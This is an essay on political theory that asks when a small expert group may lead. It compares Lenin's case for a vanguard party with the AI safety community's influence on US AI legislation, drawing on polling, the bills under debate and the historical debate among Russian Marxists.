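# When May a Small Expert Group Lead? Lenin's Vanguard Party and the AI Safety Community

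## Background: vanguard parties and the AI safety community

A few thousand people work, or are training to work, on keeping advanced AI from killing everyone. American voters as a whole rank the cost of living far above that worry. Legislators in Congress are writing a bill on how companies may build such systems. How much say over its text should each group have?

People were asking long before AI when a small group that claims to understand a situation better than everybody else may act on everybody else's behalf. Vladimir Lenin gave one of the best-documented answers in *What Is To Be Done?* (1902), where he argued that a disciplined minority had to lead Russia's workers. Such a minority is usually called a vanguard party, meaning an organised group that claims the right to lead a larger class on the ground that it holds the correct theory of that class's situation. The comparison with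 the AI safety community concerns only the claim to lead because of knowing better, since people who work on AI safety do not form a party and are not planning a revolution.

Congress has more than one bill to consider. On 19 November 2026, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced the plan for one of them in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, followed within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other serious proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE draft goes furthest, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies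 and let a federal office limit how fast a company's models become more capable.

Voters rank AI low only when they compare it with other issues. On the day of the November midterm elections, PBS News reported in *AP Voter Poll* (2026) that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an earlier survey, described in EconoTimes's *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future) came last among worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic.

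People answer differently when asked directly. In September, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent more about AI agents acting on their own. So a large majority takes the danger seriously when somebody raises it, but votes on other issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) suggests that people may also be unwilling to leave the matter to others.

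### Russia in 1902

Tsar Nicholas II ruled Russia without a parliament or a constitution. The law banned political parties, trade unions and strikes. Censors controlled the press, and the political police, the Okhrana, planted informers among the government's opponents. Those opponents therefore worked illegally or from abroad.

Industry had grown fast in the 1890s. Two to three million people worked in factories, in mines and on railways, in an empire of about 126 million, most of them peasants. These workers could act together even though the law forbade it. In 1896 some 30,000 textile workers in St Petersburg went on strike, and the next year the government limited the working day to eleven and a half hours.

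The Marxists of the time called themselves Social Democrats. In 1902 the name covered revolutionaries who expected the working class to end capitalism, though it now suggests moderate parties that want a welfare state. They looked up to the German Social Democrats, who had a legal party, newspapers, open congresses and more than two million votes in the national election of 1898. The Russians had circles, small groups of students, intellectuals and workers who met in private flats to read Marx and, from the mid-1890s, to write leaflets for strikers. The police usually found a circle before long, and circles in different cities often knew little about each other. In March 1898 nine delegates met in Minsk to found the Russian Social Democratic Labour Party. The police arrested most of them within weeks, and for some years the party barely existed.

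Lenin, a lawyer whose real surname was Ulyanov, missed the Minsk meeting because he was in Siberian exile for his part in a St Petersburg circle. He left Russia in 1900 and helped to found *Iskra* ("The Spark"), a newspaper that émigrés printed in Germany and smuggled to the circles in Russia. *What Is To Be Done?* grew out of its editors' quarrels with other Social Democrats and was published in Stuttgart.

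Marxists define a class as a set of people who stand in the same relation to the means of production. Capitalists own the factories, while workers own none and have to sell their labour for wages. Class doesn't depend on belief, so a weaver who revered the Tsar was as much a member of the working class as one who hated him. A party, by contrast, is something people choose to join. Russia had no national elections in 1902, so a party there was an organisation of active revolutionaries rather than one for winning votes, as it mostly is today. These revolutionaries probably numbered a few thousand, and they claimed to act for millions of people whom nobody had asked or could lawfully ask.

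### The AI safety community

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates, funders and policy staff who work mainly on severe harm from advanced AI. Its oldest organisation dates from 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, helped to found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute first aimed to speed up the development of superhuman AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to think such a system might well kill everyone, and the institute turned to preventing that. His essays attracted a circle of readers, the "rationalists", who argued about the problem on blogs and on the website LessWrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, then brought the argument to a general audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book became a bestseller and, according to Transformer, was part of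 the reason OpenAI was founded.

Much of the AI safety community's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by explicit reasoning. The movement first focused on global poverty, but some members concluded that lowering the risk of extinction would do more good than anything else they could fund. Plenty of people belong to only one of the two communities, but many of the best-known people in AI safety speak at effective altruism conferences and share the same donors. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy, a smaller grantmaker, supports some similar projects.

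The AI safety community numbers roughly a few thousand people, including trainees, and the evidence doesn't allow a more precise figure. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, gives a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Somewhat more than half of these did technical research, and the others worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The present number is probably higher. Two organisations that train newcomers expect about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others to pass through the field's programmes in 2026, though not all of them will stay. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, counts nearly 1,000 former students in full-time AI safety jobs. That is hard to reconcile with a total of little more than a thousand unless the field has grown or BlueDot defines the jobs more loosely. The numbers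 at AI companies look smaller. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people who concentrate on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. All these counts depend on who is labelled as working on AI safety, and they miss academics who study the same problems under another name.

The community's overlap with the AI companies puzzles outsiders most. OpenAI's founders spoke of the dangers of AI from the start, and in 2021 a group of its staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted a company more devoted to safety. Both companies employ safety researchers while competing to build the systems those researchers worry about. A survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts what big mistakes the community was making. In an answer quoted by Transformer, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said that if people deeply worried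 about the climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong.

Others in the community treat the companies as opponents. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, signed a letter to Senate leaders with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and others. The signatories asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and the right of states to go further. They wrote that the companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies also signed, but AI is only one of many subjects they work on, and signing the letter does not make them part of the AI safety community.

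There are also a small number of protesters. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came when Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. One demand at such protests is that chief executives promise to pause if all their rivals do the same, which is cautious for a street protest.

These people disagree about how much to involve the public. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement might neglect existential risk while trying to satisfy everyone's other complaints, and might damage the community's credibility as experts. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks Congress will act in any case and will listen to whichever constituencies have organised. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, long regarded mass persuasion as a distraction but have since changed their approach. In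 February 2026 they hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at their offices.

Members of the AI safety community most commonly think they have a better understanding than other people of how capable AI will become and how soon. Many would add that they understand why nobody can yet make a very capable system reliably do what its makers intend, and why a failure might be impossible to reverse. Some also believe they know which laws would help. These claims vary considerably in strength. The signatories of the September letter wrote of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, he expected every human being to die. Leicht speaks of a "huge epistemic gap" between the rest of the world and those who think they are on the inside, but this wording leaves open whether the insiders are right.

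The closest thing to a vanguard claim comes from an outsider's article in Transformer, which says the field grew from the idea that "a small group of very smart people can save the world" without anyone's permission. Putting the point sharply helps the article's argument that the community should broaden its base, and many members would reject the description.

### Levels of influence, accountability and legitimacy

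The question of whether such a group may "lead" is too vague, because people can influence a policy to very different degrees. Five levels of influence cover most cases. Suppose a doctor believes that the water in her town's swimming pool makes children ill.

1. Arguing in public. She writes to the local newspaper. Everyone is free to ignore her.
2. Advising officials. The town council invites her to a meeting, listens, and votes as it likes.
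3. Drafting rules. The council asks her to write the pool's hygiene rules and then votes on them. Councillors can change her text, but they start from it, and few of them will notice what she left out.
4. Blocking decisions. As health inspector she can close the pool, though she cannot tell the council how to run it.
5. Deciding alone. She writes the rules, opens and closes the pool, and needs nobody's agreement.

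The level depends on the power a person has in practice, whatever their job title. If none of the councillors can check the doctor's advice and they therefore always follow it, she is called an adviser but is more like a decision-maker. In the AI case, the September letter to the Senate belongs to the first level. All three bills would give government officials the power to stop the release of a model, which belongs to the fourth level.

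Accountability is the ability of those affected to learn what was done, demand reasons and impose consequences, including removal. Some of these parts can exist without the others. For example, a council might publish all the inspector's decisions and question her about them each month, but have no power to dismiss her. Parents would then get information and reasons but have no way to impose consequences. An illegal party struggles to provide any of the three, because it cannot safely publish even its leaders' names.

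Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that others must live under, which is different from being correct. A football referee's decision to disallow a goal binds both teams even if it is wrong, and a spectator who had a better view and judged the goal correctly has no authority to overturn it. Much of the dispute about vanguards, both in Lenin's time and in the case of AI, is about whether superior knowledge can ever give a group legitimacy or only equip it to give good advice.

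### Who the five steps are for

People have to judge particular claims of this kind before the scientific argument about AI risk is over. A legislator must decide how much of an AI safety group's draft to adopt. A journalist must decide whether to present the group's spokesman as an expert, a lobbyist or both. A funder may have to choose between paying for research and paying for a campaign, and members of the AI safety community must decide how much power they should seek.

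Five steps can help someone decide whether a small group that says it understands AI risk better than the public may direct policy on the public's behalf. The first is to state what authority the group claims and whether knowledge could justify it, and the second is to test whether the group does know better. The third is to find out what the public thinks, both before and after people have had a chance to learn about the subject. The fourth is to test any appeal to urgency or secrecy. The fifth is to choose a level of influence, a route to it and the checks that should go with it. The steps work equally well for people who think the danger is overblown and people who expect the worst, because a group can be right about a danger and still ask for too much power.

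## Lenin's argument that a disciplined minority must lead

Lenin wrote *What Is To Be Done?* to win an argument with other Social Democrats. In 1897 some of them started an underground paper in St Petersburg, *Rabochaya Mysl* ("Workers' Thought"). Its first leading article praised the workers for taking their fate out of their leaders' hands. It argued that strike funds were worth more to the movement than a hundred other organisations, and that workers should fight for themselves and their children, not for some future generation. *Rabocheye Dyelo* ("Workers' Cause"), an émigré journal, took a milder position. It argued that socialists should begin with wages and factory conditions and let political demands grow out of those.

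In *What Is To Be Done?*, Lenin called both groups Economists. By Economism he meant the belief that socialists should mainly support workers in their fight with employers and let politics follow from that fight. He conceded that the name fitted badly, because the Economists did want some political measures, such as factory laws. The editors of *Rabocheye Dyelo* rejected the label and called Lenin's side slanderers. Most readers now know the Economists only through Lenin's quotations, which he broke up with sarcastic exclamation marks, so their case probably looks weaker than it was.

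Both sides argued in terms of spontaneity and consciousness. Spontaneity is action that people take without theoretical guidance, and consciousness is action guided by theory. The Economists accused Lenin's newspaper, *Iskra*, of belittling spontaneity. He answered them in chapters II to IV, and although he did not number his premises, the answer comes down to five:

1. By their own efforts alone, workers reach only trade-union consciousness, the awareness that they must combine, fight employers and press for labour laws.
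2. Socialist theory came from educated members of the propertied classes.
3. Workers will not form an independent ideology unaided, so anyone who belittles socialist theory strengthens the ideology of the ruling class.
4. Socialists must therefore bring theory to the workers "from without".
5. Under police rule, this work needs trained, centralised and secret revolutionaries.

### What workers reach unaided

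Lenin supported premise 1 by comparing two generations of strikes. Russian workers who struck in the 1860s and 1870s, and even earlier, often smashed machines, and he thought they had acted mostly out of desperation and a wish for revenge. Strikers in the 1890s made definite demands, chose their moment and discussed what had happened at other factories. Lenin considered this great progress. He even called spontaneity "consciousness in an embryonic form", so he saw the difference between the two as one of degree. But the strikers did not see, and in his view could not have seen, that their interests clashed with the whole political and social system. From there he jumped to a general law, which he said "the history of all countries" proved.

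Lenin's examples included England and Germany. English workers had the strongest unions in Europe and had long pressed for the right to strike and for laws protecting women and children, yet their unions were hostile to socialism. In Germany, Berlin's workers had supported the liberal Progressives, and the city became a socialist stronghold only after many years of struggle, begun by Ferdinand Lassalle, who founded the first German workers' party in 1863. In 1902 some German workers still belonged to Catholic or liberal unions.

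So a strong labour movement can go for decades without turning socialist, but Lenin had no way of showing that one could not turn socialist without the help of socialist intellectuals. He would have needed to observe, over a long period, what workers came to think in a movement that such intellectuals had left alone. Russia was an especially poor test, because the Tsar's bans and censorship alone might explain why few workers there had a worked-out political theory. Premise 1 generalises from a handful of cases that an advocate picked, and its "could not" is much stronger than those cases support.

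The claim is also narrower than people often suppose. Lenin thought that workers would ask the state for better terms within the existing system but would not, on their own, arrive at the idea of replacing it. He was not accusing them of apathy or of caring only about pay, and he added in a footnote that unions had always carried on some political agitation.

### Where socialist theory came from

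Premise 2 rests mostly on biographical facts. Marx and Engels belonged to the educated middle class, and in Russia too intellectuals had taken up Marxism independently of the strikes. No one in the movement disputed this, but Lenin wanted more support for it, so he quoted almost a page from the German journal *Neue Zeit* by Karl Kautsky, then the most respected Marxist theorist.

Kautsky was criticising the Austrian party's new draft programme, which said that as capitalism grows, workers become conscious that socialism is possible and necessary. He noted that England's workers should then have been the most socialist in the world, but Marx's critics were already pointing out that they were nearly the least. He argued that socialism and the class struggle both have their roots in the capitalist economy, but arise side by side, and neither produces the other. Modern socialism requires deep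 scientific knowledge, which is held by the bourgeois intelligentsia (educated people from the propertied classes). Individuals among them worked socialism out and passed it to the more intellectually developed workers, who carried it into the class struggle where conditions allowed. He concluded that socialist consciousness is "something introduced into the proletarian class struggle from without".

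Lenin cited the passage for Kautsky's authority, but it also contains an argument, which is weakest where Kautsky treats science as belonging to one class. Few workers in the 1840s could get much of an education because they had little access to schooling and little free time, and those conditions can change.

Lenin seems to have noticed the problem, because he added a footnote to the quotation saying that workers do take part in creating socialist ideology, but as theorists, "as Proudhons and Weitlings". Pierre-Joseph Proudhon was a printer and Wilhelm Weitling a tailor, and each developed his own version of socialism. Workers' Liberty's *The origins of Bolshevism* (2017), an account by a British socialist group, adds the German artisan Joseph Dietzgen, who independently reached ideas close to those of Marx and Engels. He too drew on bourgeois learning, and he was as untypical of his class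 as Marx and Engels were of theirs. Premise 2 therefore describes most of the people who developed socialist theory, but it is false if it means that nobody else could have done so.

In the same footnote Lenin asked for more such workers and said they should read general literature rather than the thin material written "for workers". He then corrected himself, saying that workers already read whatever the intelligentsia read, and that only "a few (bad) intellectuals" thought it enough to tell them about factory conditions.

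### Only two ideologies

In support of premise 3, Lenin argued that workers who have no theory of their own cannot simply do without one. In a society divided into classes, he held, people can choose only between bourgeois and socialist ideology. He expected bourgeois ideology to win wherever socialists failed to oppose it, because it was older and more fully developed and its supporters had far more means of spreading it. He granted in another footnote that workers "spontaneously" gravitate towards socialism, because it explains their misery better than any other theory, but he thought the pressure from bourgeois ideology was stronger.

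Lenin had some decent evidence that if socialists did not lead the workers, others would. German liberals who wanted unions without socialism had used nearly the same phrases as *Rabochaya Mysl* about fighting for oneself and one's children. In Russia, Sergei Zubatov, the head of the Moscow secret police (the Okhrana), was sponsoring legal workers' associations to keep their members loyal to the Tsar.

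The claim that there are only two ideologies is much harder to test, because Lenin made it true by definition. Suppose an English boilermaker reads Marx, thinks for a year and decides he prefers a strong union and a shorter working day. For Lenin, he is under the influence of bourgeois ideology, as is every other worker who hears the socialist case and rejects it. Their disagreement can't count as evidence against the theory, because premise 3 already explains it away. This is the most dangerous step in the argument, and Lenin barely defended it.

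### Bringing theory "from without"

Premise 4 is Lenin's conclusion from the first three. He put it aggressively in chapter II, where he wrote that the task of Social Democrats was "to combat spontaneity" and to turn the labour movement away from its drift towards plain trade-unionism. Because "from without" comes straight after Kautsky's page, it seems to mean from members of another class.

In chapter III Lenin defined the phrase differently. He wrote that political consciousness must come from beyond the fight over pay and conditions, from "outside the sphere of relations between workers and employers". Workers lacked knowledge of how all the classes dealt with one another and with the state. A weaver cannot learn from her work how the government treats peasants, students or religious minorities, but she can learn it from a newspaper edited by another weaver. In this second meaning, the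 knowledge comes from outside the dispute with employers, but the person who teaches it may belong to any class. Lenin never said which meaning he preferred, though the second is much easier to defend.

Lenin wanted leaders like the German socialist Wilhelm Liebknecht rather than Robert Knight, secretary of the English Boilermakers' Society. Knight helped his members get better terms, while Liebknecht attacked the whole system and spoke up for anybody it injured. Lenin called a leader of Liebknecht's type "the tribune of the people".

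Lenin's evidence that workers would welcome such leaders came from leaflets. When the circles began to print accounts of factory abuses, workers flooded them with reports of their own, and some employers gave way as soon as a leaflet appeared. Lenin expected political exposures to have the same effect, which was a reasonable extrapolation. He also wrote a speech for an imaginary worker, who tells the intellectuals that workers are "not children to be fed on the thin gruel" of economic politics and that they want to know everything others know. Since Lenin invented the speech, it is evidence only of his own view of workers, whom he evidently saw as impatient with their teachers.

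Lenin asked why Russian workers so seldom protested against the flogging of peasants or the persecution of religious sects. "We must blame ourselves", he answered, because the revolutionaries had not told the workers enough about these abuses. He also wrote that a party had to do more than call itself the vanguard, because other opponents of the Tsar would not take its word for it. It had to act so that they would recognise its lead.

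### The police and the professional revolutionary

The best evidence in the book is for premise 5. It is Lenin's description, in chapter IV, of a typical circle between 1894 and 1901. Some students get to know a few workers. They have no link with older revolutionaries, and sometimes none even with circles in other parts of the same city. They hand out leaflets, win sympathy, collect money and begin to plan a newspaper or a demonstration. The police have known the leaders since their student days and wait until there is enough evidence for a trial. Then they arrest nearly everyone, leaving a few at liberty "for breeding", so that a new circle will grow and lead the police to more people.

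Lenin drew partly on his own time in a St Petersburg circle. He also cited an opponent, a contributor to *Rabocheye Dyelo* who signed himself B-v. B-v estimated that a young agitator could work for perhaps four to six months before the arrests came. In several places workers had begun to avoid the intellectuals because their carelessness brought the police. In two and a half years, local groups in six cities had produced thirty issues of illegal newspapers, or one issue per city every six months. Lenin was sure that the same people working together on one paper could have published sixty issues, if not a hundred, but this was a guess.

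Another revolutionary journal, *Svoboda*, drew the opposite lesson from the arrests. It argued that the police could easily wipe out "a dozen wise men", but that nobody could destroy an organisation that embraced the masses. Lenin replied that *Svoboda* had confused the movement with its organisation. The police could never remove all the sources of discontent behind the movement, he argued, but they could easily arrest a committee, and a dozen trained people were harder to catch than a hundred untrained ones. He claimed that no revolutionary movement lasts without a stable group of leaders, that it needs them more as more people join, and that they should mostly be professional revolutionaries. Under an autocracy, he argued, the more strictly the organisation limits its membership to such people, the harder it is for the police to uncover, and the more people outside it can take part in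 the movement.

Lenin wanted to centralise secret work, such as drafting leaflets and making rough plans, in a small group of professional revolutionaries. Unions, reading circles and study groups would be as numerous, open and loosely organised as possible. He denied that the professionals would "do the thinking for all". He did not consider how much a single spy near the centre could learn. A decade later, Roman Malinovsky sat on the Bolsheviks' Central Committee while the Okhrana, the tsarist secret police, paid him as an informer.

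### Publicity, election and the exemption

The Economists' allies abroad had told their editors to fight for a "broad democratic principle" inside the party. In section E of chapter IV, Lenin wrote that this principle requires election to all offices and full publicity, both to members and to people outside the organisation. Nobody, he wrote, would call an organisation democratic if it hid itself from everyone but its members. By these two standards he called the German party, with its open congresses, democratic.

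Lenin argued that publicity and election together weed out bad leaders. People in politically free countries, he said, take election for granted, and the political arena there is as open to view as a theatre stage. Everyone can learn from the press and public meetings how a politician began, how his views developed and how he behaved at a difficult moment. Party members can then decide whether to elect him to a particular office. If he makes mistakes, he feels the effects himself and has to prove publicly that he can recognise and avoid them. Lenin compared this process to natural selection and said it eventually puts each person in the job that suits them.

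Although Lenin opposed liberal democracy, he made a strong, short case for accountability by pointing out that voters can't punish a mistake they never hear about.

Russia under the Tsar had none of the conditions for broad democracy in the party. A revolutionary who must hide his identity from nine out of ten supporters cannot stand for election among them, and they cannot judge work they must not know about. Elections would also help the police make mass arrests and would distract practical people with drafting paper rules. Lenin concluded that broad party democracy in these conditions was "a useless and harmful toy".

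The exemption from elections therefore applies only where the police force a party into secrecy. Without publicity, members could not judge the candidates they were voting for. Where a party can work openly, Lenin's account of how elections produce good leaders applies in full. Premises 1 to 4 do not depend on secrecy. He thought that socialists had to bring theory to the workers in Germany too, where the party was legal and members could question and replace their leaders. In a country with a free press, then, his argument supports a small group's teaching role but not its secrecy.

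Lenin called for elections within the party once Russia gained some political freedom. Draper (1990), in *The Myth of Lenin's "Concept of The Party"*, collected Lenin's writings from the revolution of 1905. In February Lenin drafted a resolution promising that under political freedom the party "can and will be built entirely on the elective principle". In October a general strike forced the Tsar to concede civil liberties. In November Lenin called for a new congress and for committees to be elected, and he told the party to take in workers by the hundreds and thousands. He wrote that the Bolsheviks had always recognised that they would have to adopt elections once political liberty came.

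In 1902, Lenin named nobody except the party to decide when conditions were free enough for elections. Outsiders had no test for judging whether that time had come, and no way to object if the leaders kept postponing them.

Lenin also offered little in place of elections in the meantime. He insisted that members of a secret organisation were still under control because they trusted one another completely, knew that real revolutionaries would "stop at nothing" to get rid of an unworthy comrade, and feared the opinion of other revolutionaries. He quoted an opponent, the editor Serebryakov, on the famous revolutionaries of the 1870s, who led because their comrades had confidence in them, though nobody had elected them. These checks operated only among revolutionaries, so the millions of workers on whose behalf they acted could not use them.

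Lenin was also not much worried that a secret, centralised group might launch a rash attack. He accepted that this was possible in the abstract, but argued that in Russia a strong organisation would prevent rashness, because the terrorists and hotheads came from a movement without one. He could not have known this, since no such organisation existed yet.

Section E contains a separate argument for professional leadership, one that applies even in free countries. Lenin had read in Sidney and Beatrice Webb's history of English trade unions that early unions put every question to a vote of all members and had them take turns in office. Several of their funds went bankrupt before the members realised that they needed an insurance expert's advice to set contributions and benefits. He also pointed to German workers, who kept the same few tried leaders, August Bebel among them, for decades. Lenin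 was surely right that democracy leaves room for experts and full-time officials. But in these examples the English experts only advised, and the German leaders stayed because the members kept choosing them.

### The dispute over Lenin's elitism

For most of the twentieth century, Western historians read the book as a manifesto for rule by an elite. D'Amato (2008), in *The myth of Lenin's elitism*, complains that with few exceptions they still did, and quotes the verdict that Lenin had openly become "a Jacobin or a Blanquist". A Blanquist was a follower of Auguste Blanqui, the French revolutionary who hoped to seize power through a small conspiracy. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes, among the best-known supporters of this reading, held that by about 1900 Lenin had lost faith in the workers and returned to an older Russian tradition of conspiracy. International Viewpoint's *Lenin Reconsidered*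 rejects the usual version, in which Lenin invented a party of intellectuals that would take power and rule for the workers, and this led directly to Stalin. Draper points out that Stalin's party schools also treated the book as the founding text, but approved of it.

Many of Lenin's sentences support the reading that he despised workers, but many others don't fit it. He wrote that workers "could not" have reached socialist consciousness, that it had to come from without and that socialists must combat spontaneity. He also blamed the movement's crisis on its leaders, who lagged behind "the spontaneous upsurge of the masses". He said it was immaterial whether a professional revolutionary had started out as a student or a worker, and that the "first and most pressing duty" was to train workers until they equalled the intellectuals in party work. He thought a gifted worker-agitator should not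 have to spend eleven hours a day in a factory, so the party should support him, move him from town to town and let him learn the whole trade of a revolutionary. Lenin planned to put workers in charge of his secret organisation, which he would hardly have done if he despised them.

Hal Draper was an American socialist who wanted to defend Lenin against both Stalin's and the Cold War historians' versions of him. He argued that the notorious theory in chapter II was Kautsky's, and that Lenin's footnotes were a polite attempt to soften it. Draper could find the theory nowhere else in Lenin's writings. He also accused the historians of confusing the question of who started the socialist movement with the question of who should run it, since intellectuals could have started it without being entitled to go on running it.

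His most important evidence is a speech Lenin gave at the party's 1903 congress, where delegates attacked the thesis. Lenin replied that he had never denied workers a share in forming ideology, and had called the shortage of worker-leaders the movement's greatest deficiency. The Economists had gone to one extreme, he said, so "somebody had to pull in the other direction", and he had done it. A few days later he added that party organisations should not consist only of professional revolutionaries. According to the minutes of the Russian Social-Democratic Labour Party, Julius Martov, who was about to become Lenin's chief rival, defended the thesis, so few delegates can have thought it was peculiar to Lenin.

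The historian Lars Lih, who retranslated the whole book, reached a similar view using Russian and German sources of the time. *Lenin Rediscovered* (Lih, 2005) argues that Lenin was optimistic about workers and wanted to copy the German party as closely as the police would allow. *Scotching the myths about Lenin's "What is to be done"* (Lih, 2010) advises reading the chapters in reverse order, because the practical plan is at the end and the polemics at the front were added late and written quickly. The Kautsky passage had only just appeared in print when Lenin included it. Lih also explains that revolutionaries used the Russian word *konspiratsiia* for the craft of avoiding arrest. They practised it to get forbidden news to as many readers as possible, unlike conspirators, who keep knowledge inside a small group.

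Lih and Draper disagree about the 1903 speech. Draper takes it as an admission that Lenin habitually exaggerated to correct other people's exaggerations. Lih denies that Lenin thought he had gone too far and says he apologised only for expressing himself badly. Draper's reading is closer to Lenin's words. But Lenin could say he had pulled hard in one direction without admitting he was wrong, and he was defending himself before a hostile audience. When he reprinted the book in 1907, he cut one section of chapter V, on internal party squabbles, and some minor polemical remarks, but kept the thesis.

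Both defenders sometimes overstate their case. Lih says that Lenin "did not say that workers could not obtain proper class consciousness". That is true only if one adds "with help", because Lenin plainly said they could not obtain it alone. Draper maintains that a professional revolutionary was simply someone who gave most of his spare time to the cause, which is hard to reconcile with the passage about taking gifted workers out of the factory. Other Marxists also have doubts, including Molyneux, who thinks in *Marxism & the Party* that the revolution of 1905 changed how Lenin saw the relation between party and class. Lenin's own writing supports this view. In November 1905 he called the working class "instinctively, spontaneously Social-Democratic", which he could scarcely have written in 1902.

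Draper and Lih make the stronger case about Lenin's attitude to workers. He thought workers would understand socialist theory quickly, could add to it and should supply many of the party's leaders. But Draper and Lih do not resolve the problem of his attitude to the theory. He was certain that it was correct, he had a ready explanation for why any worker might reject it, and until the Tsar fell or gave way he offered workers no way to overrule the people who taught it. By 1904, the revolutionaries Rosa Luxemburg and Leon Trotsky were attacking him for the power this gave to a party's leaders.

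## What Lenin's critics answered, and what happened after 1917

When Luxemburg and Trotsky attacked Lenin in 1904, they were answering his new book, *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, as much as his pamphlet of 1902. The book, published that May, was a long account of the quarrel that had split the party at its second congress in the summer of 1903. Lenin's supporters won the congress's elections to the central bodies and took the name Bolsheviks, from the Russian word for majority. Martov's supporters became the Mensheviks, from the word for minority. In the book, Lenin described the revolutionary Social Democrat as a Jacobin joined to the organisation of class-conscious workers. (The Jacobins governed France during the Terror of 1793–94.) He also defended strict central control, which is why Luxemburg and Trotsky wrote so much about how a party's centre treats its branches.

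### Plekhanov: workers would get there anyway

Georgi Plekhanov, the founder of Russian Marxism and an editor of *Iskra* alongside Lenin, rejected premise 1, that workers reach only trade-union consciousness on their own. Mayer (1997), in *Plekhanov, Lenin and Working-Class Consciousness*, reviewed Plekhanov's writings from before his break with Lenin in November 1903 and found that he held this position throughout. Plekhanov thought workers first fight for small concessions, then come to see themselves as a class, and finally understand that they must take over the state. He thought educated socialists could speed this up, but that it would happen without them. In 1889 he wrote that a working class with no allies among the intelligentsia would still understand its interests and find leaders in its own ranks.

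He had some evidence from his youth. In the late 1870s he belonged to the Populists, who hoped for a peasant revolution. When the Northern Union of Russian Workers put political demands into its programme, the Populist intellectuals advised it to stick to the economic struggle. This advice resembled Economism, and the workers ignored it. The union's founders had mixed with intellectuals and knew about the German socialists, so this isn't a clean test. Still, it fits badly with Lenin's view that workers look no further than their employer until somebody teaches them to.

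Plekhanov said later that he had told Lenin about the pamphlet's errors as soon as he read the draft, and that Lenin promised corrections but made hardly any. Lenin denied that the pamphlet had cooled their relations. Two letters that Pavel Axelrod, another *Iskra* editor, wrote in the spring of 1902 support Plekhanov's account. Plekhanov and Lenin also clashed over the party's draft programme. Plekhanov had written that consciousness spreads among workers as their discontent grows, and Lenin objected that it "must be introduced by us". Plekhanov nevertheless defended the pamphlet at the congress, arguing that Lenin had been writing polemic and not a philosophy of history, a defence that Mayer calls opportunism.

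The historians Samuel Baron and Neil Harding disagree with Mayer and argue that Lenin got his theory from Plekhanov. The best evidence for this view is an 1883 draft programme in which Plekhanov's group wrote that even the possibility of a purposeful workers' movement depended largely on the intelligentsia. But the group cut every mention of the intelligentsia from the final version. Mayer has the stronger case, at least from the later 1880s onwards.

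Plekhanov never said how long the workers would need without teachers, so no delay could prove him wrong, and in that respect he is as hard to test as Lenin. But his claim changes what the educated minority may ask for. If the workers can't do without their teachers, as Lenin held, ignoring the teachers endangers the whole cause, whereas on Plekhanov's view it only delays the cause.

### Luxemburg: the committee learns from the movement

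Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish revolutionary who had made her name in the German party, attacked premises 4 and 5 in *Organizational Questions of the Russian Social Democracy*. It was published in July 1904 in *Neue Zeit* and in *Iskra*, which the Mensheviks by then controlled. Lenin held that socialists had to bring theory to the workers from outside. Luxemburg answered that, at least in tactics, the leaders had learned more from the workers than they had taught them.

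Luxemburg's evidence was three turning points in the Russian movement. A general strike in St Petersburg in 1896 opened the period of mass economic struggle. Student demonstrations there in March 1901 began the period of street protest. The third was a general strike in Rostov-on-Don, which she dated to 1903, though it began in November 1902. It grew "all by itself" into political demonstrations and huge open-air meetings. She said the party's organisations contributed almost nothing to any of the three. She thought a powerful central committee would probably have made matters worse, because its cautious instructions would have confused the local committees while the crowds pressed on.

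Luxemburg also tried to explain why central bodies grow conservative. When a movement wins new ground, she argued, its leaders learn to work it thoroughly, then defend it and stop looking for more. The German party had become so skilled at parliamentary politics that its members refused to discuss what they would do if the government abolished general suffrage. Luxemburg had experienced this herself, and Molyneux describes how she increasingly fought the inertia of the party's dominant group.

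Luxemburg accepted centralism in principle. She wanted a single party for the whole empire, and she thought a centre could properly carry out the majority's will if there were many politically educated workers and they were free to influence the party through a press and open congresses. Russia did not yet meet either condition. Luxemburg argued that a central committee could not act "provisionally", by "tacit delegation", for a majority that was not yet able to rule, because the committee would then control the workers who were supposed to control it.

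This is her best argument, because it shows what goes wrong when a committee makes all the decisions until its followers are ready. She thought people learn to govern themselves by doing it, and by unlearning the habits of obedience they picked up in factories and barracks. They can't do either while the committee decides everything for them.

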